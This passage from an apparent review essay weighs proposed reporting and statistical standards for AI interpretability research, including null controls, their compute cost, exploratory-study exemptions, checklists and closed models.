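The second audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. The result of 0 out of 30 is therefore almost no evidence about whether such sections exist. The result of 0 out of 10 is more informative because the first coder searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and don't treat them as representative.

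The coders in the second audit also disagreed about how much each paper disclosed. They gave the same code for 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their proposal, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. The coders could equally have disagreed because they were asked to judge each paper's assumptions from its abstract.

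Lin and Liu are also too harsh when they write that Wang and colleagues' paper never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. The paper reported backup heads, which are direct evidence of one kind of parallel pathway. It didn't present this finding as a test of an assumption, though, so Lin and Liu's format would have made the finding's importance clearer.

A claim that a head is needed relies on assumptions about what the replacement does to the rest of the network. The case for disclosing those assumptions doesn't depend on how many other papers state theirs.

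### Whether the rules cost too much

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that most of the extra work takes little compute. Several kinds of null, such as shuffled labels or rotated saved activations, need at most one forward pass, and a bootstrap can reuse the saved activations.

The worked example needs 600 runs without the null comparison, three for each of the 200 items: one on the original prompt, one on the altered prompt and one with head H replaced. The 39 null heads add 39 × 200 = 7,800 runs, which makes the total 14 times as large. But the prompts are about a dozen words long, and a small network can process thousands of them in minutes. Publishing the item file requires no extra runs.

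The reply therefore holds for patching, steering and probing in small and medium-sized networks. It doesn't hold when the null takes a lot of compute to train, as with SAEs trained on random networks. Lan and colleagues concede that testing the largest models exhaustively takes too much compute. In these cases, authors can run fewer nulls, report how many they ran and make a weaker claim.

### Exploratory work

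The exemption for exploratory studies in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sensible, but authors could call a study exploratory in the limitations section and still state its result as a fact in the abstract. Lin and Liu's rule that authors must state in the abstract what kind of claim they are making would help prevent this. In an exploratory paper, authors could describe head H as a candidate for further tests, but could not claim that the network needs it.

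Even exploratory studies can benefit from a simple control. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as plain text and asked which data set each network came from. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, Claude answered correctly with 90% confidence. Ahmed then changed the order of the network's outputs. Claude still worked out which four outputs belonged together, but it assumed the standard order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

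Ahmed ran each control only once and describes the study as exploratory. The controls still changed the conclusion. Without them, Claude's right answer would have suggested that it could read the meaning of each output from the weights. The exemption should therefore excuse authors from running a full set of nulls, but they have little reason to skip a control that takes a single run.

### False confidence from a checklist

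Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that guidelines should be only one part of an evaluation. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill an assumptions section with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell these from real disclosures. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a busy reviewer may still treat a complete checklist as a substitute for reading the paper. Neither group has tested whether its rules lead to better papers or reviews.

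The worked report has an entry for every item in its results table, but its short claim would still mislead most readers. The reviewer could discover this by recalculating from the numbers the authors had released. Rules that require data are harder to satisfy with empty phrases than rules that require statements. To follow "publish the effect for every item", authors must release a usable file, whereas they can answer "discuss your assumptions" with a paragraph that would fit any paper.

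### Usefulness as the only test

Some researchers would judge an interpretability method by whether it works in practice. If a steering vector makes a model less sycophantic, they may not care why. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark without a null or a measure of uncertainty can also produce false findings.

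These replies hold for most of the rules. Tan and colleagues' steering vectors often worked on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts, which matters to anyone who deploys them. Similarly, engineers who edited head H to fix mistakes with names would probably see a large improvement on prompts like T7 and very little elsewhere. But the objection holds against part of Lin and Liu's proposal, because someone who claims only that a method improves a score doesn't need to defend assumptions about the mechanism behind it.

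### Other objections to common standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also answers people who expect better methods, rather than statistics, to solve the field's problems. It points out that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This reply is convincing for false positives but less so for instability, where better scoring methods such as CEAP have also helped.

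The paper argues that even if a network implements one true algorithm, as some people think, and researchers should simply look for it, they would still need evidence that favours that algorithm over its rivals. This argument holds because the rules don't assume that several explanations are equally true.

Lan and colleagues consider the objection that the field is too young or changes too fast for standards. They reply that early drafts of standards can be revised and that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last. The objection is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about particular algorithms, but not a reason against publishing prompts and scores, which readers can use whatever the method.

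### Models that authors can't release

Researchers at AI companies often study models whose weights and activations are secret, so they can't give outsiders everything needed to repeat a measurement. They can still publish much of what the worked report contains. Its item file has two prompts and three numbers per row, and its null file has only effects, so neither includes activations or weights. The reviewer found T7 using only these two files, so secrecy about a model is a poor reason to withhold item scores. If the prompts are sensitive, researchers could publish template labels instead, but the reviewer then couldn't have noticed that T7 has two sentences.

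Without access to the model, readers have to trust the measurements. If the code had replaced the wrong head, the item file would look just as orderly. Authors can reduce the need for trust by releasing the code and repeating the experiment on an open model, or by giving an outside auditor access to the closed one. The first option shows that the code works but not that the result holds for the closed model.

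A closed model can also change or disappear. Ahmed lists this as a limitation, because a later version of Claude may answer differently. But the image networks in that study were Ahmed's own, so scripts could compare many of the values in Claude's answers with the actual weights. Saving the model's answers and the data needed to check them preserves at least that part of the evidence.
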